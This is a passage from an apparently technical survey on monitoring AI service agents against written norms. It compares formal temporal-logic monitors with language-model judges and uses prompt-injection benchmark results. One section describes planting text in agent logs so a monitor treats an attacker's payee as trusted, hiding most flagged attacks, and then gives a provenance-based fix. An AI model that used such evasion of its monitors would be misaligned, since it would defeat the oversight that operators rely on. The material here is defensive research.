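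The shop could also avoid some of the interpretation by giving the agent an accept_return tool and instructing it to call the tool whenever it accepts a return. The call would work much like "mine" in the auction. The shop would still have to check the prose, because the agent might accept a return in a message without calling the tool, and customers rely on what they read. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements. But the labeller would only have to find messages that seem to accept a return without a matching call, and a person could review those.

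### Which wrong labels change a verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct, assuming a perfect labelling function that never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. If each step instead had an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, a 200-step trace would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

Many of these errors are harmless. If the labeller mistakes a greeting for a delivery update, nothing happens, because none of the three norms mentions deliveries. A wrong label changes a verdict only if it changes what the monitor has stored for some norm and later events don't undo the change. For a single order, the important cases are these:

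| Wrong label | Effect on N1 | Effect on N2 |
|---|---|---|
| An approval that never happened | Hides a later violation | None |
| A real approval missed | False alarm if a large refund follows | None |
| An acceptance that never happened | None | False alarm after 48 hours if the agent pays nothing |
| A real acceptance missed | None | Hides a late or missing refund |
| A large refund that never happened | False alarm if no approval came first | Hides a late or missing refund |
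| A real large refund missed | Hides a violation if there was no approval | False alarm after 48 hours |

A false approval can't reverse the verdict if it arrives after the monitor has reported a violation of N1. A false alarm on N2 creates a second error, because it brings N3 into force and the shop then owes a voucher to a customer whom it paid on time.

Some errors also have many more chances to hide a violation. Suppose the agent pays $350 without approval after 50 steps of conversation. The labeller can miss the payment only at that one step, with a 1% chance. But a false approval at any of the 50 earlier steps would also hide the violation. If the labeller wrongly reports an approval for this order at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The shop can remove nearly all of that risk by taking approvals only from the supervisors' own system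 instead of the chat.

A missed acceptance may be easier to recover from, because agents repeat themselves. If the labeller misses "send it back" on Monday but recognises "as agreed, we'll take the machine back" on Tuesday, N2 still comes into force, but its deadline is one day late.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but Kekatos and colleagues describe their remaining errors as systematic. The "ack" keyword mislabelled the same Slack tools every time and did not affect other tasks. Such errors can ruin every trace of a certain kind while leaving most traces unaffected. They are also easier to fix, since changing one keyword corrected all 595 calls.

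Alamdari and colleagues offer the version of their program that resets after each verdict as a partial remedy for noisy labels, since one false alarm matters less if monitoring continues. Resetting works badly with the earlier formula for N1, "no refund above $200 until approved, or no refund above $200 ever". A genuine approval makes the formula true, which resets the monitor, so it requires another approval. When the agent pays the approved refund, the monitor reports a violation. The version of N1 that checks for an earlier approval each time the agent pays a large refund doesn't have this problem.

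### Turning a written policy into a formula

The formula is also a translation, in this case of the shop's written policy into logic. A mistake in it affects every run, whereas a wrong label affects one trace at a time. However, a person only has to check each formula once. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes this kind of translation as labour-intensive and error-prone. Alamdari and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their experiments, because people translated the rules for two of the environments by hand and software compiled the rules for the third from a formal planning language.

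Many current methods translate a sentence into a formula in two steps. A language model first *lifts* the sentence into a formula with placeholders, so that N1 becomes "whenever P happens, Q must have happened before". *Grounding* then replaces P with a refund above $200 on some order and Q with an approval for that order. In the contracts paper, a fixed procedure does the grounding, and the software then translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

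Grounding, or matching placeholders to real propositions, appears to be harder than translating sentences into logic. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that models translated very accurately when the sentences already contained placeholders, but were notably less accurate at grounding. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested the whole task by giving models a description of the setting and counting the formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct one. GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and 14.7% with five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.4%, and the paper's own system got 27.8%. The general-purpose models mostly failed by using names that didn't match the description or by inventing new ones. With examples, GPT-4o wrote well-formed formulas 78.2% of the time, so most of its mistakes would not have produced an error message.

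Those two models are out of date, and newer ones write formal rules more fluently. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules that restrict what software agents may do on a computer. All the rules compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Each cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer to write it. But a compiler checks only a rule's form, so a translation of N1 would still compile if it set the limit at $2,000 instead of $200. The researchers therefore had two other model agents cross-check the rules and had people review 100 of them.

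Restricting the vocabulary prevents invented names. Li and colleagues allow their language model to use only actions, argument names and values that appear in the run, and their software reports any clause it can't express in those terms. A shop should probably take the vocabulary from its full list of tools and records instead, because a run that breaks N1 may contain no approval at all. With either vocabulary, a model can still choose a real but wrong name, such as the voucher event where the policy means a refund.

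To catch such mistakes, Palumbo and colleagues require *coverage*, meaning that every relevant clause of the policy has a rule, and *faithfulness*, meaning that every rule follows from its clause. They number the clauses, have a translator that can't see the original wording put each rule into English, and compare the result with the clause. Hiding the original is sensible, since a translator that could see it might simply repeat it.

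*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how well back-translation works, using rules about who may use which data. The check found 26 of the 31 errors that remained in the extracted rules, or 24 when a model from a different family did the judging. It did best on the most common error, finding 17 of the 18 cases in which the software recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Such errors are a concern for N1, because the approval for order 18 could excuse the refund on order 17 if the rule lost the words "for that order".

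The check can also fail on ambiguous policies, because if two models misread a clause in the same way, the English version will match the original and the check will pass. Palumbo and colleagues also have a model judge the agent's proposed actions directly from the written policy, and they compare its decisions with those of the formal rules. They acknowledge that this comparison measures agreement with a model's interpretation, and that only an independent human specification could show whether the rules are correct.

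People can't reliably interpret formulas either. *STL* (2023) tested how well participants, from experts in formal methods to people with no earlier training in them, could validate a system from its specification in temporal logic. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how readable they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of LTL, catalogues common misunderstandings and warns that software will apply a misunderstood formula without any safeguard.

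The refund example in the contracts paper has this kind of problem. Its formula sets a $42 limit and also forbids any refund until an approval. In LTL, "until" requires the approval to happen eventually, so a conversation in which the customer only asks about opening hours would fail the final check. Back-translation might not reveal this, because "no refund until a supervisor approves" sounds right in English whether or not the formula requires an approval.

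It is easier to judge a short example than a formula. A shop manager who has never seen a temporal operator can decide whether each of the following traces should count as a violation of N1, and a programmer can then run the formula on them:

| Trace | N1 violated? | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about opening hours | No | Requiring an approval in every conversation |
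| approved(order 18), then refund(order 17, $350) | Yes | Ignoring which order the approval is for |
| refund(order 17, $350), then approved(order 17) | Yes | Accepting an approval that comes too late |
| refund(order 17, $200) | No | Writing "$200 or more" instead of "more than $200" |
| Two refunds of $150 on order 17 | The policy doesn't settle this | Choosing an interpretation without asking the shop |

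*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. A better translator can't fix the last row, because it depends on a decision that the shop hasn't made. The manager has to make that decision, and should record it in the written policy as well as in the formula.

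## What can a monitor conclude from an incomplete or untrustworthy log?

Once the manager has settled what N1 means, the monitor still depends on its log, which may lack events or contain false ones. Suppose the shop's logging software goes down for an hour on Tuesday, and the Wednesday deadline for order 17 passes with no refund on record. The agent may have broken N2, or it may have issued the refund during the outage.

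Criado and Such work out which verdicts a monitor can safely give when its record is incomplete. It can confirm that an agent fulfilled an obligation, such as issuing a refund, if the record shows that the agent did so. It can't confirm a violation, because the refund may be in the missing part. For a prohibition the reverse holds: one recorded forbidden act proves a violation, but only a complete record can prove that there was none. In all other cases the verdict is "unknown". This differs from the "undecided" verdict on an unfinished trace, which later events may settle, because waiting doesn't fill in missing past events.

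N1 is harder to monitor than a plain prohibition because it has an exception for approved refunds. A recorded refund of $350 proves a violation only if the record of approvals is complete. The shop can therefore tolerate gaps in its chat log better than gaps in its payment and approval records.

The formulas in earlier sections did not account for missing log entries. MonPoly treats "no approval so far" as true whenever the log contains no approval. This relies on the closed-world assumption that anything unrecorded never happened, which is reasonable for a supervisors' system that stores every decision, but not for a log with an hour missing.

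### Filling the gap from its effects

A monitor can sometimes infer what it didn't observe. In the main example from Criado and Such, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another one occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The robots start in offices A, D and E. Cameras record the robot from A moving to B in the first step and the robot from E leaving A in the second. The robot from E must have entered A in the first step, when A was still occupied, so it broke the rule. The robot in D could only have gone to A or E, which were both occupied, so it broke the rule either way. A monitor that checks only the recorded moves detects neither violation.

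The method lists every combination of unseen actions that fits what the monitor has established about the situation before and after. It accepts only the actions that appear in all of them, so it never reports an action that might not have happened. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so a faster version considers each agent separately. In simulations of the robots, the faster version detected 39% more violations on average than a monitor without reconstruction when the share of corridors with cameras varied, and 43% more when the number of corridors varied. In randomly generated scenarios, the average gains were 74% and 56%. These gains are relative to the violations detected without reconstruction. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, for example, detection rose from 31% of violations to 52%.

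This works because a robot has few possible moves. The monitor needs a list of every action and its effects, and it must assume that nothing changes except through those actions. Nobody could write such a list for what a language model might say to a customer, so the method can't recover a missing chat message. The method works much better on the shop's payment records. If order 17 showed no refund before the logging failure and a $350 refund afterwards, somebody paid it in between. If only the agent can pay refunds, the agent fulfilled N2. If human staff can pay them too, the monitor can tell that the customer got the money but not who sent it.

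### Monitoring a weaker rule

Another option is to change the rule. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) uses the example of a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera shows whether a car is going faster than 70. For a car going 70 or slower, the monitor can't determine whether the driver is speeding, so its verdict is "undefined". The paper's method replaces the limit with the closest rule the camera can check, which is that nobody may exceed 70. The monitor then misses every driver doing 70, but anyone it reports has certainly broken the original limit.

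The general recipe for a prohibition is to narrow when it applies, narrow the forbidden act, and widen the condition that ends it. For an obligation, the recipe is to widen what counts as doing the required act. For instance, software can't easily judge whether a lecturer has given a student proper feedback, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. The recipe provably gives the best available substitute, meaning that no other rule the monitor can check catches more violations without ever accusing an innocent agent. Finding the substitute can take exponential time, but this hardly matters with only three norms.

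For the shop, the important part of the recipe is the ending, because an approval ends N1 for an order. If the log shows that a supervisor wrote a message about order 17 but not what it said, the safe version of N1 has to treat the message as an approval. If the log contains no information about approvals, any refund might have been approved, so the safe version can never report a violation. The shop would then have to choose between this version and a closed-world rule, which would report a violation for every large refund.

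### Several monitors with partial views

Sometimes the evidence of a violation is split among several monitors. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, by Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, describes a motorway with a priority lane. A driver in that lane must leave it or hold a permit before traffic becomes heavy. One kind of monitor records which cars are in the lane, another measures traffic density, and a third checks permits, so none of them can detect a violation alone. Each monitor therefore passes its observations to its neighbours, and each transfer takes one time step. A monitor reports a violation only if every history that fits its observations contains one.

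The drawback is delay. The shop's chat software records accepted returns, its payment system records refunds, and its supervisors' system records approvals. If approvals take up to ten minutes to reach the monitor, it has to wait ten minutes after a large refund before it can report a breach of N1. The delay wouldn't matter to an auditor, but a monitor that must stop the payment would have to hold the money for ten minutes or query the supervisors' system directly. If two systems have no connection, the delay is infinite and some violations may never be detected.

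Observation also costs money, and *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives a method for choosing sensors on a limited budget. In its example, the rules of a smart home forbid turning the thermostat up, turning it down, or opening a window while the air conditioner is on. A window sensor costs 1, an air conditioner sensor costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor is poor value because an open window breaks a rule only when the air conditioner is running, which that sensor can't detect. The air conditioner sensor is enough to check both thermostat rules. By the same reasoning, the shop should probably connect its approval records before it pays for a better tool for reading chat messages.

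In an open marketplace, the monitors may be agents that need an incentive to monitor. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a website whose users pay one token to post and earn tokens by finding posts that break the rules. If one post in ten breaks the rules, finding one earns ten tokens, so each check earns one token on average. When violations are accidental, this scheme can sustain a stable arrangement in which users check every post.

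Perfect enforcement is impossible when violations are deliberate. Suppose a site rewards checkers for finding bad posts. If they caught every one, nobody would submit bad posts, and checkers would have no reason to look. They would then only pretend to check, and bad posts would benefit their authors again. The site should therefore check only a random share of posts. If a bad post is worth twice as much to its author as a good one, checking half of all posts makes the two equally valuable on average. The designer can make violations as rare as desired but can't eliminate them. This argument assumes that a checker who looks always finds the violation and can prove it easily, which is plausible for a copyrighted picture but less so for misleading advice.

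### Five rules on recorded agent runs

Researchers tested the older methods mostly in simulations. These methods assume that the monitor's observations are accurate, as Criado says explicitly. Kekatos and colleagues instead tested a formal monitor on records of language-model agents. They applied the five general rules described earlier, which require an approval before a risky action, to runs that other researchers had published, and ran no agents themselves.

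Most of the AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The data contain 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 harmless ones. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, where each attack is a chain of calls that look innocent individually, the 71.8% reported earlier refers to alarms on the harmful last step. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

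The AgentDojo averages hide large differences between the four kinds of work in the benchmark:

| Type of task | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The monitor flags banking attacks very well, but it also flags four in five ordinary banking tasks. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a rule against moving money without approval fires whenever the agent moves money, as it usually does in banking tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. The runs also contain no times, so the monitor couldn't check rules with deadlines.

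Other models showed a similar pattern. Across the 22 models that AgentDojo covers without added defences, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

Timing also matters if the aim is to stop an attack. In 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks, at least one rule fired before the last harmful call, usually just one call earlier. In another 17.7% the first alarm came at that call, and in the rest there was no alarm. The 52.4% may overstate how often the rules caught the attack itself early. An attacked agent often carries out the user's own task as well, and the rules fire on any risky action, so the legitimate part of the run probably triggered some of the early alarms.

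### How many alarms would be true?

A monitor that catches 70% of attacks and flags 29% of harmless runs may sound useful, but its value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 run in 100 is a successful attack and the rest are harmless. In 10,000 runs, the AgentDojo rates would give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 2,901 | 6,999 | 9,900 |
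| Total | 2,971 | 7,029 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,971 alarms are true, about 2.4%, so someone who investigated every alarm would read about 42 runs for each attack found. That is still better than choosing runs at random, since 2,971 random runs would contain about 30 attacks. The absence of an alarm is also slightly reassuring, because it lowers the chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.4%.

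The 1% is an assumption, and a shop whose agent reads only its own customers' messages might face far fewer attacks. The sample of harmless runs is also small. With 36 alarms in 123 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%, so between about 1.8% and 3.1% of alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about 0.7% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can help choose runs for people to review but shouldn't block an agent's actions, and these figures support that conclusion. Even the review would be a lot of work, because people would have to check nearly a third of all runs.

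### Why the approvals were missing

The approvals could have been absent because the benchmarks didn't record them or because nobody gave any. Kekatos and colleagues first searched the names of the tools the agents called. They found approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 labelled records in R-Judge. They then searched what the users wrote.

In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, at the start. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, so no approval could have occurred. The closed-world assumption is correct here, but the approval rule doesn't suit the situation, because a user who opens with "pay this bill" has already asked for the payment.

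STAC has several user messages per run. The second search raised the count from 6 chains to 39, or to 70 with looser wording, but only 3 of the chains had an approval before the harmful step, when it could have made a difference.

The researchers then counted approvals in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Its written policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

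| | AgentDojo | STAC | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the relevant action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

In all 1,039 tau-bench runs with an approval, the customer was replying to an agent message that contained no tool call, so these look like real answers to proposals. The missing approvals therefore result from how people build attack benchmarks and are not a general feature of agents' logs. This is encouraging, because tau-bench resembles the shop far more than AgentDojo does.

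The tau-bench runs don't show that the five rules would work well there, because the benchmark has no attacks on which to measure detection. About 89% of the runs included a change to the customer's data, and in roughly four in ten of those, the search found no approval. Some of those agents may not have asked for approval, and some customers may have agreed in words that the search missed. None of the 26 tools in tau-bench records an approval, so a monitor would have to read the chat to find one. N1 also requires a supervisor's approval, and a customer's agreement to a refund doesn't meet that requirement.

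### Tying a payment to a known payee

The AgentDojo logs contained some useful history. For example, in two banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions in the legitimate run, but to an account that appears only in an email in the attacked run. Both runs use the same three tool names, so a monitor can distinguish them only by comparing the payee with earlier log entries.

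The payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues wrote makes this comparison. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A corresponding rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The 20-percentage-point drop in banking false alarms is based on only 25 harmless runs, where alarms fell from 11 to 6. The median drop across the 22 models was smaller, at 8 percentage points. The researchers report that the change is highly significant and that no harmless run gained an alarm, but no run could have gained one, because the new rule fires only in cases where the old one already did.

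The overall effect is also modest, because a harmless run that no longer sets off the payment rule may still set off another. Replacing the old rules with both new ones, and leaving the other three unchanged, lowered the share of harmless runs flagged across all four kinds of task from 29.0% to 24.2% and left detection almost the same. If 1 run in 100 were a successful attack, about 2.8% of alarms under the new set of rules would be true.

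A shop could do better than a bank here because it has less need to pay strangers. A refund should normally go to the card used for the order, so a rule that checks for this would rarely flag legitimate refunds. It would also catch an agent that a fraudster had persuaded to pay someone else.

### When the log itself is the target

The payee rule depends on provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from and whether that source is trustworthy. An agent's log contains emails, documents and web pages that outsiders wrote, so an attacker can influence what the monitor reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting text in the logs of attacks that the two new rules had flagged. The planted text made the attacker's account or address pass as a known one in 94% of the banking cases and 99% of the email cases, and the alarms disappeared. The runs were recordings, so the planted text did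 not change the agent's behaviour.

The researchers then changed the rule so that a payee counts as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. The planted text didn't answer any lookup, so the rule ignored it. In the same tests, none of the flagged attacks escaped, and the rates of detection and false alarms didn't change. The fix would fail against an attacker who controlled the system being looked up or who could forge the lookup as well, and the researchers tested only one family of attacks.

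They also measured what a monitor of banking runs gains as its log becomes richer:

| The log records | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks that planted text could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also which lookup the recipient came from | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | Could not test: none in 1,545 runs | | |
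| Also times and the state of the account | Could not test: no times in any run | | |

The second and third rows are identical except in the last column. A company that tested both versions of the rule on ordinary traffic, or even on ordinary attacks, would find no difference and might well choose the simpler one. Its weakness appears only when someone attacks the monitor as well as the agent.

In the shop, the approval is the obvious target. If the monitor accepted any text in the log that looked like a supervisor's consent, a customer could try to supply such text. This is another reason to take approvals only from the supervisors' own system. The monitor should also check that each approval answers a query about the same order. Kekatos and colleagues suggest similar protections for payments: a trusted contact should date from before the current session, an approval should name the exact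 payee and amount, and a new payee should need explicit confirmation. They couldn't test these protections because the benchmarks lack the necessary data.

### What the log should contain

To make such rules testable, the researchers propose that every entry in an agent's log should have twelve fields. The coffee machine refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Monday 12:00 |
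| Actor | The service agent |
| Tool | issue_refund |
| Action | Refund |
| Object | Order 17 |
| Recipient | The customer's card |
| Source | The order record, where the agent looked up the card |
| Approval ID | None |
| Session ID | The chat with this customer |
| State before | Nothing refunded |
| State after | $350 refunded |
| Trust domain | The shop's own payment system |

Current benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software running the agent has all twelve fields at the moment of the call, so recording them takes little extra work. Based on the approval counts, they also warn that an approval field stays empty if nobody gets the chance to approve anything.

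The format would work well for N1 and the payment half of N2. It has no field for the amount, but a monitor could calculate that from the two states. Because the format describes tool calls, the shop would need another kind of entry for a return that the agent accepts in a chat message. That entry would need to reference the message so that a person can check the label.

A log can be missing entries even when every entry it contains has all twelve fields filled in, as with the lost hour on Tuesday. Numbering the entries would reveal most gaps. The two state fields would help catch what numbering misses, such as a payment made outside the logged tools. If one entry ends with nothing refunded on order 17 and the next entry for that order starts with $350 refunded, the log is missing a payment. Criado and Such made the same inference about the robot in office A.

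## Does a formal monitor find violations better than a language model reading the log?

Even with a perfect log, the shop needs formulas, event definitions and a labelling function before a formal monitor can produce a verdict. It could skip all three by giving a language model the log and plain-English rules and asking which rules the agent broke. Researchers call a model used this way a language-model judge.

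*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* uses a language model to check agents during its simulations. The prompt contains the norms, the agent's recent actions and the reason somebody gave for reporting the agent. The model returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain or 0 for no violation, and adds an explanation of one to three sentences. The shop could adapt this prompt in a few minutes.

Some multi-agent researchers also favour using a language model. Savarimuthu and colleagues argue that symbolic reasoning is brittle, that the nuances of norms are hard to capture in logic, and that people already discuss norms in ordinary language. A language-model judge can try to apply a rule such as "give no misleading advice", which a formal monitor can't interpret without help. The judge may also improve when a stronger model is released, whereas fixing a badly written formula requires rewriting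 it.

### Judges on their own

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of language models as judges of event sequences. The test used 80 generated stories about a couple with two young children. Each story lists 6 to 30 events, such as a person entering a room, someone moving an object or a phone ringing. Ten household norms applied, such as keeping vegetables in the refrigerator and not disturbing the father in his study. Three people judged each story, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

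GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 86% of the judgements, Mixtral on 81% and Llama 2 on 58%. But GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people saw and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. Those rates imply that about one judgement in five concerned a violation, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with the majority about 79% of the time.

The models also did worse on obligations (68% correct on average) than on prohibitions (82%), which suggests they may have trouble with N2 and N3. For GPT-4, however, two rules account for the whole gap. It scored 62.5% on the refrigerator rule and 70% on a rule that the person closest to a ringing phone must answer it, but it averaged 92.5% on the other three obligations. The phone rule depends on where everyone is, and the researchers hadn't given the models a floor plan.

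Some of the missed violations were probably cautious answers. The models could reply "cannot be determined", and GPT-4 often did, but the researchers counted this as "no violation" because the human verdicts never used that option. The researchers also had to try several prompts before settling on one that says nobody else is in the house and that an event didn't happen if the story doesn't mention it. Like a formal monitor, a language model judge needs this closed-world assumption, and someone has to state it in the prompt.

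Later models did much better on an easier test. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested models on 30 stories of about 100 words, written with GPT-4o's help. Each story concerns one everyday norm, such as not littering, and comes with eight questions. GPT-4o answered 237 of the 240 questions correctly (98.75%). The models had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for not punishing a violator. N3 is similar in that it is also a rule about what must follow a violation. However, a short story about a single norm is very different from a service log, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

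A judge can also err in the opposite direction. *PROBE* (2026) trains models to audit tool-using agents, and its researchers compared a judge with human verdicts on four policies that require interpretation. Two of the researchers labelled the cases themselves:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge found 38 of the 42 violations, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. All of its alarms on one policy that the researchers rated critical were false. The researchers re-scored their results with fixed checks so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on the judge. The judge should have had the advantage on these rules because they were vague, so a judge may also fail on rules that a formal monitor can't handle.

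### Monitors against judges on the same logs

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They had several language-model agents plan deliveries, cook, and measure temperatures in the three simulated environments they also used to test labelling. The agents had to follow 27 rules in the delivery task, 4 in the kitchen and 5 in the science experiments. One rule requires package 2 to arrive before package 1. Another requires an agent that picks up a knife to chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps.

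The researchers then audited the logs in four ways:

- A judge received the log and the rules in English.
- A judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A judge received the examples and a list of the relevant facts that were true at every step, all of them correct.
- A language model labelled each step, and a formal monitor worked out the verdicts by progression, the formula-rewriting method described earlier. It started afresh after each verdict.

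They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of violations found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is stricter than accuracy when violations are rare. GPT-4's results on the household stories give an F1 of about 0.6 despite 86% accuracy, and the *PROBE* judge's results give an F1 of about 0.38.

Across 40 runs, the language-model labeller with the formal monitor had the highest average F1 in all three environments. The models tested ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even small labelling models combined with the monitor beat the largest models working as judges.

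Giving the judges a list of correct facts, as in the third method, did not reliably raise their scores. They apparently had less trouble recognising events than working out what a series of events meant for each rule, which helps to explain why the monitor outperformed them. The monitor did better even in the delivery task, where the labellers made the most mistakes.

### What makes a log hard to judge

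To study this difficulty separately, the researchers wrote artificial logs in which every step was trivial to label, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. The events were random, so a model couldn't guess the next one from context, as it might after reading about an invoice. Each judge only had to decide whether the whole log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

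The simple rule required one event and, at some later step, another. The complex rule was a branching condition with 16 possible paths, each a sequence of events that had to occur in order. The researchers varied the number of steps between the events, the number of rules to check at once, and the number of facts in each step:

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models got worse from a distance of about 10 and fell to nearly chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too, and small models fell to chance |
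| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Small models got notably worse | Frontier models got notably worse too |
| Facts in each step | Small models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

They didn't run the formal monitor on these logs because, with correct labels, it makes no mistakes.

The tests don't fully separate the three causes. The logs grew longer as the distance increased, so the first test can't separate the effect of a long gap from that of a long log. In the complex version of the second test, the events were about 23 steps apart with one rule and 117 with five, so distance may explain some of that decline. But the effect of more facts per step appeared in logs of about 100 steps, so it is hard to attribute everything to length.

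The researchers tested seven kinds of rule in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English followed by the formula. No version was reliably better across models and rules, so the shop couldn't count on fixing a weak judge by pasting its formula for N1 into the prompt.

The shop's rules are closer to the simple rule than to the complex one. For a single order, checking N1 means finding out whether an approval came before a refund, and checking N2 means finding out whether a refund came soon enough after an acceptance. The frontier models' results suggest that a good judge could do this even in a long log. Checking three rules for hundreds of orders whose events are mixed together is harder. To make it easier, the shop could have ordinary software do part of the monitor's job by sorting the log by order number. The shop could then ask the judge about one order and one rule at a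 time.

### Was the comparison fair?

The answer key for the audits came from the same formal monitor, run with perfect labels. This is a reasonable way to score the audits because, once the formula and the facts are fixed, the logic determines the correct verdict and the monitor reliably computes it. But the monitor under test used the same formulas as the answer key, so it could lose points only through wrong labels. A real monitor may also have the wrong formula. If the shop's formula for N1 used $2,000 instead of $200, the monitor would get a perfect score under this method while missing every unapproved refund between those amounts.

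The answer key also reflects the fact that the monitor resets after a verdict. Suppose a rule says that an agent may load a package at most once, and the formula refers to the act of loading. The monitor reports the second loading as a violation, resets, and then treats the third loading as the first. A judge that sensibly reported the third loading as another violation would be marked wrong. It isn't clear how often this happened, but errors of this kind always favour the monitor.

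The choice of rules also favoured the formal monitor, since every rule in the experiments could be written in LTL. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues worked much less well on R-Judge, where the harm is often in the meaning of the text. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly for patterns in time, and that a vague description may be hard to turn into a formula.

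The judges were also instructed to do a lot at once. Each had to read a whole log and give a verdict on every action, naming every rule it broke. In the delivery task, that meant checking each action against 27 rules, and in the controlled tests accuracy fell as the number of rules grew. A judge that checked one rule at a time might have scored higher.

The biggest reason for caution is the age of the models. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the models it lists, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. The frontier models it tested already did well on the simple rule, and newer models can probably handle much harder cases involving complex rules. The experiments are good evidence that longer logs and more rules make judging harder, but poor evidence of where today's judges begin to fail. A more useful test for the shop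 would give current models real service logs, score their verdicts against people's, and include some rules that need interpretation.

### A judge that writes its own monitor

The judges in these experiments also had no tools. A current model with access to the shop's log could write a short program that lists every refund above $200 and searches for an earlier approval of the same order. The program would run in less than a second, and the distance between the approval and the refund would not affect the result.

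In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) had a language model translate a rule from English into a temporal logic that refers to past events, then write a monitor for the formula. They report a significant improvement from prompts that had the model check its own output. Alamdari and colleagues list having a language model write monitors as code among their ideas for future work.

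A judge that works like this has written a formal monitor. The program can apply N1 consistently to a million refunds, but it may apply the wrong version of N1, so somebody should first test it on the short traces suggested earlier.

It also matters whether the shop reuses the program. If the judge writes a new one for each audit, January's version might add up two $150 refunds on one order while February's checks them separately. The number of violations would then change even though the agent behaved the same way. If the shop tests one version and reuses it, the rule is still easy to set up, and each audit applies it consistently.

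### What each method costs to run

A judge takes almost no work to set up, while a monitor needs someone to write and check each formula. *ActPlane* showed that language models make this much easier, but people still have to review the results. That review may not be worthwhile for a rule that the shop will change next week.

How much text a language-model judge reads depends on when it checks the log. If a log has 200 steps of 50 words each, a judge that audits it once reads 10,000 words. A judge that checks every step as it happens, and rereads the log each time, reads about a million. A formal monitor stores only the leftover formulas, so it doesn't reread the log. But if its labelling function uses a language model that needs the whole conversation to interpret each new message, that model reads as much as the judge that checks every step. The monitor is certain to reduce reading only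 for tool calls and database records, which ordinary software can label.

### Would a second check agree with the first?

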